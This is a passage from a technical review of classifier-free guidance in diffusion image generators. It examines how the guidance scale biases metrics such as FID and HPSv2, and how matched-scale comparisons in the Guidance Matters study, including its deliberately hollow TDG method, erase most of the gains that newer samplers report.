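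Mismatches of this kind still complicate comparisons. A one-step model turns noise into an image in a single pass instead of dozens, and its developers often tune ω for FID, while commercial text-to-image systems usually run at higher scales. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a Harvard study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured eight systems on ImageNet classes. Wherever the system allowed it, the researchers tested both its published scale and a common scale of 7. Four of the multi-step systems gave these results:

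| System | ω | FID | CLIP score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 1.5 | 3.83 | 30.00 | 20.17 |
| SiT | 7 | 22.44 | 31.34 | 20.84 |
| RAE | 1.42 | 2.61 | 30.31 | 20.43 |
| RAE | 7 | 11.60 | 31.33 | 20.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.5 | 20.14 | 32.10 | 22.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7 | 20.81 | 31.96 | 21.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.5 | 25.67 | 30.96 | 22.13 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7 | 28.45 | 30.36 | 21.79 |

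At its published scale, SiT has a far better FID than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. At ω = 7 it has a slightly worse one. A paper that printed SiT's FID from the first row and its CLIP score from the second would describe a sampler that doesn't exist. (SiT has an advantage on FID here in any case, because its developers trained it on ImageNet, the source of the real images.)

For the two text-to-image systems, CLIP score and PickScore both fell when ω rose to 7. Raising the scale therefore does not reliably increase these scores on every model. It works for models whose usual scale is well below the one at which the scores peak, and the published scales of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX may already be close to that point.

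Giving every system the same guidance scale ω does not make the comparison fair either. At one step and its published scale of 1, the one-step model MeanFlow had an FID of 10.00 and a CLIP score of 29.36. At ω = 7, its FID rose to 113.34 and its CLIP score fell to 26.61. A scale that has a mild effect on one model can ruin another's output. SoFlow, another one-step model, has guidance built into its weights, so its scale is fixed. Plotting each metric over many scales gives a fairer comparison than any single setting, whether shared or tuned for each model.

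Even a full curve can rank models in the wrong order. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) plotted FID against CLIP score over a range of guidance scales for Stable Diffusion XL and two predecessors, versions 1.5 and 2.1, using 10,000 image–caption pairs from COCO. Stable Diffusion XL had the worst FID of the three and only a slightly better CLIP score, although human judges clearly preferred its pictures. Since the curves cover many scales, an unlucky choice of ω cannot explain the result. Podell and colleagues argue that COCO's everyday photographs are a poor standard for models that also aim at artistic style and visual appeal. Their human evaluations compared models, so they don't show which guidance scale people prefer.

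The Pick-a-Pic paper provides evidence that images with more visual appeal tend to have a worse FID on COCO. Kirstain and colleagues combined three models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0) with guidance scales (ω) of 3, 6 and 9. They suspect that the guidance scale causes the disagreement between FID and human preference, because larger scales give more vivid images, which people usually like but which look less like COCO photographs. Differences between the three models could also account for some of the disagreement.

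### Preference models at high guidance scales

These failures of FID encouraged researchers to rely on preference models, which have the opposite problem. *Guidance Matters* shows four pictures that Stable Diffusion XL drew for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", with these HPSv2 scores:

| ω | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

Raising the guidance scale ω from 5.5 to 20 increases the HPSv2 score by 1.14 points, with two thirds of the gain coming between 5.5 and 10. If the formula for predicting people's choices gives an HPSv2 point the same weight as a PickScore point, it predicts that 76 per cent of people would choose the picture at ω = 20 over the one at ω = 5.5. However, the researchers judge that quality has begun to degrade at such high scales.

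One prompt proves little, but the same work contains averages over 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The researchers ran plain CFG at several raised scales, each chosen to match the push of some other guidance method. Five of these runs on Stable Diffusion XL make a rough sweep:

| ω | HPSv2 | ImageReward | HPSv3 | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 6.84 | 22.50 | 31.01 | 6.112 |
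| 7.47 | 28.90 | 0.955 | 7.66 | 22.63 | 31.23 | 6.115 |
| 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 7.61 | 22.64 | 31.39 | 6.103 |
| 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 7.20 | 22.40 | 31.56 | 6.003 |
| 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 7.62 | 22.61 | 32.23 | 5.992 |

CLIP score rises with guidance scale throughout. HPSv2 and ImageReward are highest at the largest scale, while HPSv3 and PickScore gain nothing beyond about 9, and the aesthetic score ends lower than it began. At 13.51, the scores from every preference model are out of line with those at neighbouring scales, so something other than ω probably differed between the runs, perhaps the noise schedule. *Guidance Matters* has a separate sweep from 5.5 to 20 that supports the main division between metrics that favour larger scales and those that don't. Only the aesthetic score and PickScore did not favour larger scales in that sweep.

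Raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 8.91 added 0.54 to HPSv2. On 30,000 COCO captions, a similar increase (to 8.99) raised HPSv2 from 28.73 to 29.28 but worsened FID from 13.56 to 16.07. The choice of metric therefore determines whether a researcher would report an improvement or a loss.

The effect is weaker or less regular on other models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, again on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, HPSv2 rose from 26.25 at ω = 5.5 to 26.99 at 9.09, but two runs at scales between 11 and 12 gave only 26.00 and 26.66. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv2 rose only from 28.43 at ω = 4.5 to 28.53 at 9.57, and PickScore fell from 21.94 to 21.71. Together with the fall in the Harvard results at ω = 7, this suggests that the problem is most serious for Stable Diffusion XL at its ordinary setting, where raising the scale can still increase the score a lot. Many studies of guidance use this model.

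### Changing only the colour

*Guidance Matters* tested whether colour alone changes the scores. It took 20 random photographs from COCO, made versions of each at several saturation levels, and scored every version with HPSv2 and ImageReward. For each photograph, it then computed Spearman's rank correlation between score and saturation, which is 1 if the score always rises with saturation and −1 if it always falls. It repeated the test on images that Stable Diffusion XL generated for 20 prompts at different guidance scales, again correlating score with saturation.

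| Test | Score | Significant positive correlation | Positive but not significant | No positive correlation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured photographs | HPSv2 | 14 of 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Recoloured photographs | ImageReward | 14 of 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Generated at different ω | HPSv2 | 15 of 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Generated at different ω | ImageReward | 12 of 20 | 1 | 7 |

At a 5 per cent significance level, chance would produce about one significant result in 20, so 14 is far too many to attribute to chance.

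Only the recoloured photographs isolate the effect of colour on the score, because their objects, composition and sharpness stay the same. Raising ω increases saturation in generated pictures, but it may also add a missing object, remove the background or change the layout. A score that ignored colour completely could therefore still correlate with saturation. The results for generated pictures are consistent with a colour bias but do little to show that one exists.

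The photograph test has its own limits. A rank correlation shows whether a score rises but not by how much, so 14 significant results could reflect large or tiny effects. The range of saturation levels also matters. If some versions were nearly grey, it would be reasonable for them to score lower, since most people like colour in a photograph and a grey picture of a red bus fits its caption less well. A score that kept rising after the colours became garish would be a problem, but a correlation over the whole range cannot distinguish this from a reasonable penalty for washed-out pictures.

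### Alignment, taste or the training data

Some of the rise in preference scores comes from a better match to the prompt. GLIDE's human judges confirmed this for moderate guidance, and the OneIG-Bench alignment scores rise up to about ω = 8. GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position, gives similar but noisier evidence. *Guidance Matters* reports overall GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion XL under plain CFG of 55.8 per cent at ω = 5.5, 58.1 at 8.81, 59.6 at 14.12 and 56.5 at 16.05. With 553 prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly two points either way, so the gain is modest and may be partly due to chance. Better alignment is a good explanation for the early rise in HPSv2 but a poor one for any gain that remains at scales of 15 or 20.

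People's taste for vivid colour may explain more. *Guidance Matters* claims that people often prefer images with gorgeous colours, citing a psychological study of saturation and enjoyment by Lin and colleagues (2024). A network trained on people's choices would learn that taste. But taste doesn't seem to explain everything. PickScore learned from human choices in nearly the same way as HPSv2, yet it stopped rising at about ω = 9 while HPSv2 kept rising. Learning from human preferences therefore doesn't inevitably make a score keep rising, and the difference between the two probably lies in their training data.

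The *Guidance Matters* researchers suspect that the data mix colour with alignment, because images drawn with strong guidance are both more saturated and closer to their prompts. A simple calculation shows how this could create a colour bias even if people did not care about colour at all. Suppose people choose purely by alignment, A. In the training images, A has a correlation of ρ with saturation, S, and both have a variance of 1. The network can measure A only with a random error of variance n. Its best linear estimate of A is then

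k · (measured A) + ρ(1 − k) · S, where k = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + n)

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 0.5, k is 0.6 and saturation gets a weight of 0.2. On images like those in the training set, this weight makes the predictions more accurate, since vivid colour is a sign of a good match. It causes errors when someone raises saturation alone, as in the recoloured photographs, or raises ω past the point where alignment stops improving. A test on ordinary pairs of images would not reveal this problem, because vivid colour is still a sign of a good match in those images.

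Recolouring a photograph should raise its score whether the cause is taste or mixed training data, so the test on COCO photographs cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Asking people to choose between the recoloured versions would distinguish between them. If people stopped preferring more saturation beyond a moderate level but the HPSv2 score kept rising, the further rise would be error, whatever its cause.

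### If people like vivid images

Preference models are meant to predict what people like, so their high scores for vivid images are partly justified. Kirstain and colleagues' users usually preferred early Stable Diffusion XL images at a guidance scale of 9 to those at 3, so some rise in score between those settings is correct. Calling every response to saturation a bias would replace people's taste with a researcher's.

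The objection has less force at higher scales, because people eventually like the images less as the scale rises. In Nichol and colleagues' human tests, the best scale for the large GLIDE model was 3, while for the small one people slightly preferred 4 to 3. The peak evidently varies between models, so these values from 2021 can't precisely locate it for Stable Diffusion XL. They do show that a score tracking human preference should stop rising at some scale. In the astronaut example, HPSv2 rose by another 0.37 between ω = 10 and ω = 20. If people like the two pictures equally, the whole increase is error, and if they like the second one less, the error is larger.

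*Guidance Matters* reports no human study that would settle this. Its claim that image quality suffers at high scales rests on example pictures and the researchers' judgement of them. The examples make the claim plausible, but they can't show at which ω the average person would stop preferring stronger guidance. The Harvard benchmark similarly relies on PickScore as a stand-in for people when it concludes that choosing ω by FID favours images they would rate lower. A direct test would show people Stable Diffusion XL pictures generated from the same seeds at ω = 5.5, 10, 15 and 20, and compare their choices with the 76 per cent that HPSv2 seems to predict for the astronaut.

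Even a perfect predictor of which of two pictures people prefer would not detect a loss of variety, because comparing two pictures doesn't show whether ten pictures for the same prompt are nearly alike. That would matter to someone who wants ten different ideas for a poster. People's taste also doesn't justify crediting a new sampler with an improvement that plain CFG can match at a higher guidance scale. If a new method raises HPSv2 by 0.5 on Stable Diffusion XL, people may well like the results, but raising ω from 5.5 to about 9 would have given the same gain in score.

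## Eight guidance methods and one built to fail

Since 2023, researchers have proposed a series of alternatives to plain CFG that need no retraining, and the papers introducing them usually report better results than CFG at its ordinary setting. On Stable Diffusion XL, this is easy to achieve for most scores, because raising ω also improves plain CFG's scores. *Guidance Matters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested eight methods more strictly. For each one, the researchers calculated the guidance scale at which plain CFG pushes images towards the prompt equally hard, then compared the method with CFG at that scale. Seven of the methods come from earlier papers. The researchers created the eighth, Transcendent Diffusion Guidance (TDG), and present it as an example of a method that raises scores without improving pictures.

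### What the methods change

Diffusion networks contain attention layers, which let each part of a picture draw on information from the other parts. Self-Attention Guidance (SAG), Perturbed-Attention Guidance (PAG) and Smoothed Energy Guidance (SEG) blur or otherwise disturb the network's attention to get an extra, deliberately worse prediction. The sampler then pushes the image away from this prediction, much as CFG pushes it away from the prediction made without the prompt.

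CFG++ and Adaptive Projected Guidance (APG) keep CFG's two predictions but combine them differently. CFG++ interpolates between them, so its scale is below 1 (the researchers used 0.4). APG splits CFG's push into a part that intensifies the picture the network already predicts and a part perpendicular to it. It then weakens the intensifying part, which causes most of the oversaturation. FreeU amplifies certain features inside the U-Net, the type of network in Stable Diffusion XL and 2.1, and needs no extra runs of the network.

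Z-Sampling removes noise with ordinary guidance, adds noise back using a prediction with little or no guidance, and then removes it again with ordinary guidance. Mao and colleagues describe this as repeatedly injecting the prompt's signal, at about three times the computation of plain sampling.

### The effective guidance scale

Write Δ for ε_cond − ε_uncond, the direction in which CFG pushes, and let a be the method's final noise prediction minus ε_uncond. For plain CFG, a is exactly ωΔ. For any other method it has a part along Δ and a remainder r perpendicular to Δ:

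a = ωᵉ_t · Δ + r

Taking the inner product of both sides with Δ removes r and leaves

ωᵉ_t = (a · Δ) / (Δ · Δ)

This is the effective guidance scale at step t. If a method's update is (8, 3) and CFG's direction is (1, 0), the effective scale is 8 and the remainder is (0, 3). If the direction were (2, 0), the same update would have an effective scale of 4. The effective scale is also the value of ω that brings plain CFG's update closest to the method's, since it minimises ‖a − ωΔ‖².

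*Guidance Matters* instead defines the effective scale as the length of the parallel part divided by the length of Δ. The two definitions agree unless a method pushes away from the prompt at some step. An update of (−8, 3) would have an effective scale of −8 by the inner product but +8 by the ratio of lengths.

CFG++ and Z-Sampling change the partly denoised image and not the noise prediction. For these methods, the researchers compare the image before and after a step and work out which noise prediction would have produced the change. With DDIM, rearranging the sampling formula gives

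ε̃* = ( √α_t · x_{t−1} − √α_{t−1} · x_t ) / ( √(α_t(1 − α_{t−1})) − √(α_{t−1}(1 − α_t)) )

They then average ωᵉ_t over all sampling steps to get a single number, ωᵉ.

A method's nominal scale can be a poor indicator of its effective scale. On Stable Diffusion XL, CFG++ at a nominal scale of 0.4 has an effective scale of about 9, well above the default of 5.5 for plain CFG.

A rough calculation for Z-Sampling shows how an effective scale can rise without anyone setting it higher. Suppose that the network's predictions barely change during one zigzag, and that each move shifts the image by a small multiple k of the predicted noise. With ω for removing noise and ω_inv for putting it back, the three moves add up to

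−k(ε_uncond + ωΔ) + k(ε_uncond + ω_inv Δ) − k(ε_uncond + ωΔ) = −k[ ε_uncond + (2ω − ω_inv)Δ ]

Z-Sampling moves the image to where a single step with guidance scale 2ω − ω_inv would have taken it. For Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers used ω = 5.5 and ω_inv = 0, which gives a scale of 11. They measured effective scales between 10.8 and 13.5 on four of their five prompt sets, and 16 on the fifth. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, with ω = 4.5, the formula gives 9, and they measured 9.3 and 9.6. Doubling the guidance scale would therefore produce most of Z-Sampling's push along the CFG direction.

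The average over steps doesn't show when guidance was strong or weak. A method with an effective scale of 14 in the first half of sampling and 2 in the second half averages 8 and is compared with plain CFG at a constant 8. Guidance early in sampling affects an image differently from guidance late in sampling, so the two can produce different pictures even if r is zero. The effective scale also doesn't measure the size of r. For example, it is the same for updates of (8, 300) and (8, 3).

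### Win rates at the default and matched scales

For every prompt, the researchers generated one picture with the method, one with CFG at its default scale and one with CFG at ωᵉ. They counted how often the method's picture scored higher than each CFG picture, with ties going to CFG. If a method only strengthens the guidance, its win rate against CFG at ωᵉ should be close to 50 per cent.

Their largest comparison used 3,200 prompts from the dataset behind HPSv2. The results for Stable Diffusion XL were:

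| Method | ωᵉ | HPSv2, against CFG at 5.5 | HPSv2, against CFG at ωᵉ | ImageReward, against CFG at ωᵉ | PickScore, against CFG at ωᵉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.41 | 91% | 72% | 60% | 65% |
| CFG++ | 9.08 | 83% | 66% | 57% | 43% |
| SAG | 7.36 | 80% | 64% | 42% | 50% |
| SEG | 6.07 | 70% | 66% | 50% | 34% |
| PAG | 5.96 | 68% | 65% | 49% | 43% |
| TDG | 8.31 | 67% | 47% | 51% | 50% |
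| FreeU | 7.38 | 63% | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| APG | 13.29 | 18% | 19% | 39% | 44% |

Changing the opponent affected the methods' HPSv2 results to different degrees, although the abstract of *Guidance Matters* describes every method as suffering severely. Z-Sampling, CFG++ and SAG lost about half of their lead over an even split, and FreeU and TDG lost all of it. PAG and SEG kept most of theirs because their effective scales were only about half a point above the default, so the matched opponent was nearly the same as the original.

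Any HPSv2 gain from PAG and SEG must therefore come mainly from the perpendicular part of their push. The gain may still not be real, because matching the guidance scale cancels only the score errors that grow with ω, and HPSv2 could also score something that the perpendicular push produces too highly. The PickScore results suggest that it may. In the comparison between SEG and matched CFG, SEG's picture scored higher for 66 per cent of prompts under HPSv2 but only 34 per cent under PickScore, so at least one of the two metrics is wrong about which picture people would usually prefer.

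Only Z-Sampling beat its matched opponent on all three preference models. It also won 67 per cent of comparisons on the aesthetic score, but only 45 per cent on the CLIP score.

The study is less clear about how PickScore responds to the guidance scale. Its discussion lists PickScore with HPSv2 and ImageReward as strongly affected by large scales, but the study's sweep contradicts this. The win rates fit the sweep better. On the 3,200 prompts, replacing the default opponent with the matched one lowered PickScore win rates by 1 to 9 points, compared with 12 to 20 points on HPSv2 for the five methods that fell most on that metric.

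The study also used two newer judges on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. When the baseline changed from default to matched CFG, HPSv3 win rates fell from 79 to 67 per cent for Z-Sampling, from 66 to 56 for SAG and from 59 to 49 for TDG, but only from 71 to 68 for PAG and from 55 to 54 for CFG++. UnifiedReward, a general-purpose model for judging images, gave TDG, CFG++ and SAG an advantage over default CFG. That advantage almost disappeared for all three against matched CFG, while Z-Sampling and PAG kept their lead.

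### Building a method to raise the score

TDG looks much like the published methods that push an image away from a poor prediction. Before sampling starts, it replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) with blanks. At each step, it runs the network with the full prompt, with no prompt and with the damaged prompt, which gives a third prediction, ε_weak. The algorithm in *Guidance Matters* combines them as

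ε̃ = ½(ε_uncond + ε_weak) + [ωgβ / (β + 1)] · Δ + [ωg / (β + 1)] · (ε_cond − ε_weak) · ‖Δ‖ / ‖ε_cond − ε_weak‖

(A numbered equation in the same appendix has Δ in place of ε_cond − ε_weak in the last term. The algorithm is more likely to be right, since the equation would hardly use the damaged prompt.)

The factor g scales both pushes together, and β divides the total between them. For Stable Diffusion XL the researchers used ω = 5.5, g = 1.8 and β = 2.6. The ordinary CFG term then has a weight of

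5.5 × 1.8 × 2.6 / 3.6 = 7.15

This already exceeds the default of 5.5, even without the damaged prompt. The last term adds a push, 2.75 times as long as Δ, away from the prediction with the damaged prompt. If that push pointed exactly along Δ, the effective scale would be at least 9.9. The measured value is 8.3, so the push is mostly perpendicular to Δ, with a cosine of roughly 0.3 between them on average. TDG therefore does more than raise the guidance scale, but the extra part does not improve these scores. Against matched CFG, TDG's win rates on the three preference models in the table were 47, 51 and 50 per cent.

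The researchers chose TDG's g and β with a grid search, using the HPSv2 win rate against CFG at its default scale. The setting g in effect controls guidance strength, and HPSv2 rises with guidance strength, so the search was likely to settle on a value of g above 1. Because the search used HPSv2, HPSv2 is not a held-out metric for TDG.

The appendix justifies TDG with an argument that would pass in an ordinary methods paper. It says that plain CFG can only choose points on the line through its two predictions, while a third prediction extends the choice to a whole plane, where the sampler can find better images. But the plane also contains worse points, and the formula has no means of selecting the better ones. The appendix also reports that TDG on Stable Diffusion 3.5 needs only 16 steps to match the HPSv2 score of CFG at 20 steps. However, TDG runs the network three times per step and CFG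 runs it twice, so TDG needs 48 runs and CFG needs 40.

TDG would have looked like a modest success in a conventional comparison, because its HPSv2 win rate is close to PAG's and above FreeU's. Calling it a method that doesn't work goes a little far, since its pictures score about as well as those from plain CFG at a scale of 8.3, and people may well prefer those to pictures at 5.5. The results do rule out any advantage over raising ω, at least on these scores.

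### APG and the preference for saturated colour

APG won only 18 per cent of the HPSv2 comparisons with default CFG. The researchers' explanation is that APG reduces oversaturation, while HPSv2 gives saturated pictures higher scores. This is consistent with their test on recoloured photographs, but the win rate would also be low if APG's pictures were simply worse. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to ask people to judge the pictures, or measure the saturation of both sets and restore the colour in APG's pictures before scoring them again.

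The average scores complicate the explanation. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, APG had a higher mean HPSv2 than default CFG (28.70 against 28.51), even though it won only 20 per cent of the comparisons. Both results can be true if APG loses slightly on most prompts and gains a lot on a few. If its losses averaged 0.3 points, its wins would have to average about 2.15 points, nearly twice the rise in the astronaut example between ω = 5.5 and ω = 20. Alternatively, the means and the win rates may come from different runs.

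### Older models, newer models and other measures

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, replacing default CFG with CFG at a matched scale as the baseline made an even larger difference. With the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, Z-Sampling's HPSv2 win rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent and that of CFG++ from 82 to 62, while FreeU's fell only from 64 to 61. APG's win rate rose from 11 per cent against default CFG to 31 per cent against CFG at a scale of 11.19. Such a high scale evidently lowered plain CFG's HPSv2 scores on this model, making it easier to beat.

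Almost no advantage remained on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the researchers tested three methods. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Z-Sampling lost to CFG at both scales, with HPSv2 win rates of 40 and 36 per cent. PAG won 53 per cent at both scales, too close to an even split to count as a lead with 100 prompts. TDG's apparent lead again vanished at the matched scale, where its win rate fell from 61 to 48 per cent. The researchers rounded this model's weights to four bits to fit their graphics cards, which may have affected some methods more than others.

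Mao and colleagues found a similar difference between an older and a newer model in their own runs of Z-Sampling. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Z-Sampling raised the mean HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 25.34 to 26.29, but the baseline that only adds noise and redraws reached 26.00. On Hunyuan-DiT, a transformer model, Z-Sampling lowered HPSv2 slightly, from 30.22 to 30.10. These runs did not include matched CFG, so it is unclear how much of the gain on the older model came from stronger guidance.

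The GenEval results don't depend on a preference model. On Stable Diffusion XL, five of the eight methods scored below their matched opponent. TDG had the highest overall score of any method, 58.3 per cent, against 57.2 for matched CFG. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so that lead is no evidence that TDG works, and most of the other gaps are similarly uncertain. The largest gap was between FreeU, at 54.2 per cent, and its matched opponent, at 58.5.

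FID went against both methods that the researchers tested on 30,000 COCO captions:

| Sampler | ω or ωᵉ | FID | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 5.5 | 13.56 | 28.73 |
| Z-Sampling | 10.81 | 17.32 | 29.56 |
| Matched CFG | 10.81 | 14.21 | 29.22 |
| CFG++ | 8.99 | 17.27 | 29.46 |
| Matched CFG | 8.99 | 16.07 | 29.28 |

Both methods had a higher HPSv2 score but a worse FID than their matched opponents. Their perpendicular push moves the pictures further from ordinary photographs. That could mean artefacts or just a more striking style, and neither score distinguishes between the two.

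### How reliable the matched comparisons are

A win rate p measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50 per cent, that is 5 percentage points for 100 prompts, 3.5 for 200 and 0.9 for 3,200. TDG's HPSv2 win rate of 48 per cent against matched CFG on the Pick-a-Pic prompts is therefore compatible with a true value from about 38 to 58 per cent. The study labels methods by whether their average win rate exceeds 55 per cent, and with 100 prompts, chance can put a method above or below that threshold. The drops on the 3,200 prompts are far too large to be explained by chance.

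More seriously, the matched CFG runs do not form a consistent series. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Z-Sampling's matched run was the one at ω = 13.51, whose preference scores were out of line with those at neighbouring scales.

Z-Sampling's matched opponent had a mean HPSv2 of 28.80, but a straight line between the runs at neighbouring scales gives about 29.24 at that opponent's scale. Z-Sampling scored 29.31, so its lead over an opponent scoring 29.24 would be 0.07 points instead of the published 0.51. The pattern is the same on DrawBench, a collection of 200 test prompts. The matched opponent averaged 28.64 there, while the runs at a lower and a higher scale averaged 29.05 and 29.23. The same calculation reduces Z-Sampling's lead from 0.57 to 0.04.

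The opponent also looks odd on other measures. On GenEval, it scored about three points below APG's opponent, which ran at a slightly lower guidance scale. On COCO, FID was better at a scale of 10.81 than at 8.99, although stronger guidance normally makes FID worse in this range.

Different noise schedules could explain some of this. *Guidance Matters* says in an appendix caption that Z-Sampling, CFG++ and APG changed the noise schedule while the other methods used a standard one. If the schedule also differed between the matched CFG runs, their scores would depend on more than ω. The CLIP scores are a clearer sign that something else varied. On DrawBench, the CFG run matched to SAG had a CLIP score of 32.90 at ω = 7.42, and the run matched to FreeU had 29.45 at ω = 7.44. A difference of 0.02 in ω cannot cause that gap, but scoring with two different versions of CLIP could. The runs for APG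 have similarly high CLIP scores. One of them supplied the last point of the rough sweep for Stable Diffusion XL, at ω = 15.05, so guidance probably did not cause the jump in CLIP score at the end of that sweep.

The largest prompt set cannot be used to check these irregularities. The study lists identical mean scores for the 3,200 prompts and the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, presumably because of a copying error, although the win rates for the two sets differ. The published figures therefore don't show whether Z-Sampling's 72 per cent win rate also came from an unusually weak opponent.

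These doubts affect the only method that did well in the study. Four of the study's eight authors (Lichen Bai, Shitong Shao, Zikai Zhou and Zeke Xie, *Guidance Matters*) also co-wrote the Z-Sampling paper. This doesn't suggest that they weakened the competing method on purpose, since they published the numbers that reveal the problem, along with results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in which Z-Sampling loses. But it is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the comparison, with one noise schedule and one version of each score throughout.

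### A matched opponent or the best one

Even with clean data, CFG at ωᵉ may be the wrong baseline. Comparing a method with it shows whether the method does anything beyond pushing along the CFG direction, but a user who wants better pictures needs to know whether the method beats plain CFG at its best available scale. The answers can differ. At a scale of 12 or 13, plain CFG may already be oversaturated. A method that pushes equally hard without oversaturating would rightly win that comparison, yet its images might be no better than those from plain CFG at 8.

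The mean scores allow a rough version of the second comparison. For each prompt set, the table below shows Z-Sampling and CFG++ next to the highest value that any plain CFG run reached on Stable Diffusion XL:

| Prompts and score | Z-Sampling | CFG++ | Best plain CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 | 29.31 | 29.21 | 29.30 |
| Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward | 1.037 | 1.025 | 1.032 |
| Pick-a-Pic, PickScore | 22.67 | 22.60 | 22.64 |
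| DrawBench, HPSv2 | 29.21 | 29.14 | 29.23 |
| DrawBench, ImageReward | 0.724 | 0.742 | 0.770 |
| DrawBench, PickScore | 22.37 | 22.34 | 22.40 |

Neither method is meaningfully ahead of CFG anywhere. Choosing the best of nine CFG runs after the fact favours CFG a little, and for HPSv2 and ImageReward the best run was the one matched to APG, with its suspicious CLIP scores. Still, these averages support the study's central claim better than its win rates do. On commonly used measures, raising ω did as well as either of the two methods with the highest HPSv2 win rates, and plain CFG needs only about a third of Z-Sampling's computation.

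Equal scores don't show that the pictures are equally good. Plain CFG at ω = 15 may get more of its score from saturation than Z-Sampling does, in which case Z-Sampling's pictures would be better.

### Five of the methods on newer models

In *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models*, Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin (2026) tested CFG++, APG, SAG, PAG, SEG and three other methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base, a 2026 model. They measured results with GenEval, DPG-Bench (a benchmark of long, detailed prompts) and three parts of OneIG-Bench, covering objects, written text and reasoning, and used no preference models.

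The tuning also differed from TDG's. Sergievskii and colleagues looked at images for a small fixed set of prompts, rejected settings that repeatedly caused oversaturation, halos or duplicated structures, and chose one that followed the prompts without an obvious fault. They did not use benchmark scores to choose. Someone has to make such a choice because even APG and CFG++ still need a hand-picked scale, as *Guidance as Variance Matching* points out.

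To separate real differences from luck, they redrew the list of prompts at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every score each time. This showed how far a difference between a method and CFG can move merely because of the choice of prompts. Differences within a margin that covered 95 per cent of these movements counted as unresolved. For GenEval, the margin was 2.7 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.8 on FLUX.2. The changes in GenEval relative to CFG, next to those that *Guidance Matters* reports for Stable Diffusion XL at its default scale, were (in percentage points):

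| Method | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | +0.8 | +6.0 | −2.4 |
| APG | +0.1 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| CFG++ | +2.4 | −3.8 | −8.2 |
| SEG | −2.6 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| PAG | −2.7 | −6.0 | −5.1 |

SAG's gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was more than twice the margin, but on FLUX.2 none of the eight methods improved on CFG by more than the margin on any of the five main scores. Both models still needed guidance, since switching off CFG cut GenEval from 65.5 to 36.7 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 78.6 to 34.6 per cent on FLUX.2.

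SEG and PAG scored lower than CFG on GenEval for all three models, although the loss on Stable Diffusion XL was within sampling error. On that model, HPSv2 had scored their pictures higher than those of matched CFG for about two thirds of prompts. If HPSv2 predicts people's taste correctly, the pictures must be more attractive for reasons unrelated to getting the requested objects right. APG had by far the worst HPSv2 win rate, but it was the only one of the five that never fell below CFG on GenEval. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it also improved the OneIG object score by more than the margin, from 0.713 to 0.763, with a small but resolved loss in reasoning. APG's low HPSv2 win rate is therefore unlikely to reflect a failure to follow prompts, though the models and settings differ too much between the two studies to rule this out.

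Sergievskii and colleagues tried only one configuration per method and used no human judges. A wider search might have found better settings, especially for SAG, PAG and SEG, where the user must also choose which layers of the network to disturb.

According to their summary of the original papers, none of these five methods was first evaluated with HPSv2. SAG and PAG were compared with CFG on FID and the Inception Score, CFG++ and SEG mainly on FID and CLIP score, and APG on FID, recall and saturation. HPSv2's bias toward strong guidance explains why some of them do well in a present-day comparison against CFG at 5.5, but it cannot explain the results that their developers first reported. The CLIP scores may also have been inflated, because CLIP score rises with ω on many models too, so a matched CFG baseline would have been just as useful for checking the early claims about CFG++ and SEG.

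## Drawing many images and keeping the best-scoring one

Best-of-N is the simplest form of selection. The user draws N images for a prompt from different random seeds, without changing the sampler's steps, and keeps the one with the highest score.

### CLIP reranking in DALL·E

OpenAI's original DALL·E, from 2021, generates a picture as a sequence of discrete codes rather than by diffusion. A decoder turns the codes into pixels, and a temperature setting controls how random each choice of code is. DALL·E was often combined with best-of-N using CLIP as the verifier, which is known as CLIP reranking. For the sample pictures in the GLIDE paper, Nichol and colleagues kept the best of 256 DALL·E images per caption.

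They also asked people to compare GLIDE's images, which they never reranked, with DALL·E's. The percentages show how often people preferred GLIDE, so a lower figure is better for DALL·E:

| DALL·E's images | Temperature | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reranked | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| Reranked | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| Not reranked | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| Reranked | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |

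By the Elo formula, reranking raised DALL·E's caption-match rating by about 120 points at a temperature of 1.0 and by about 100 at 0.85. Its photorealism rating rose by about 40 points at 1.0 and fell by about 40 at 0.85. If each figure rests on 1,000 answers, chance could explain both changes in photorealism but neither change in caption match. People therefore also judged that the images CLIP scored higher fitted their captions better, so reranking really improved the quality that CLIP is supposed to measure.

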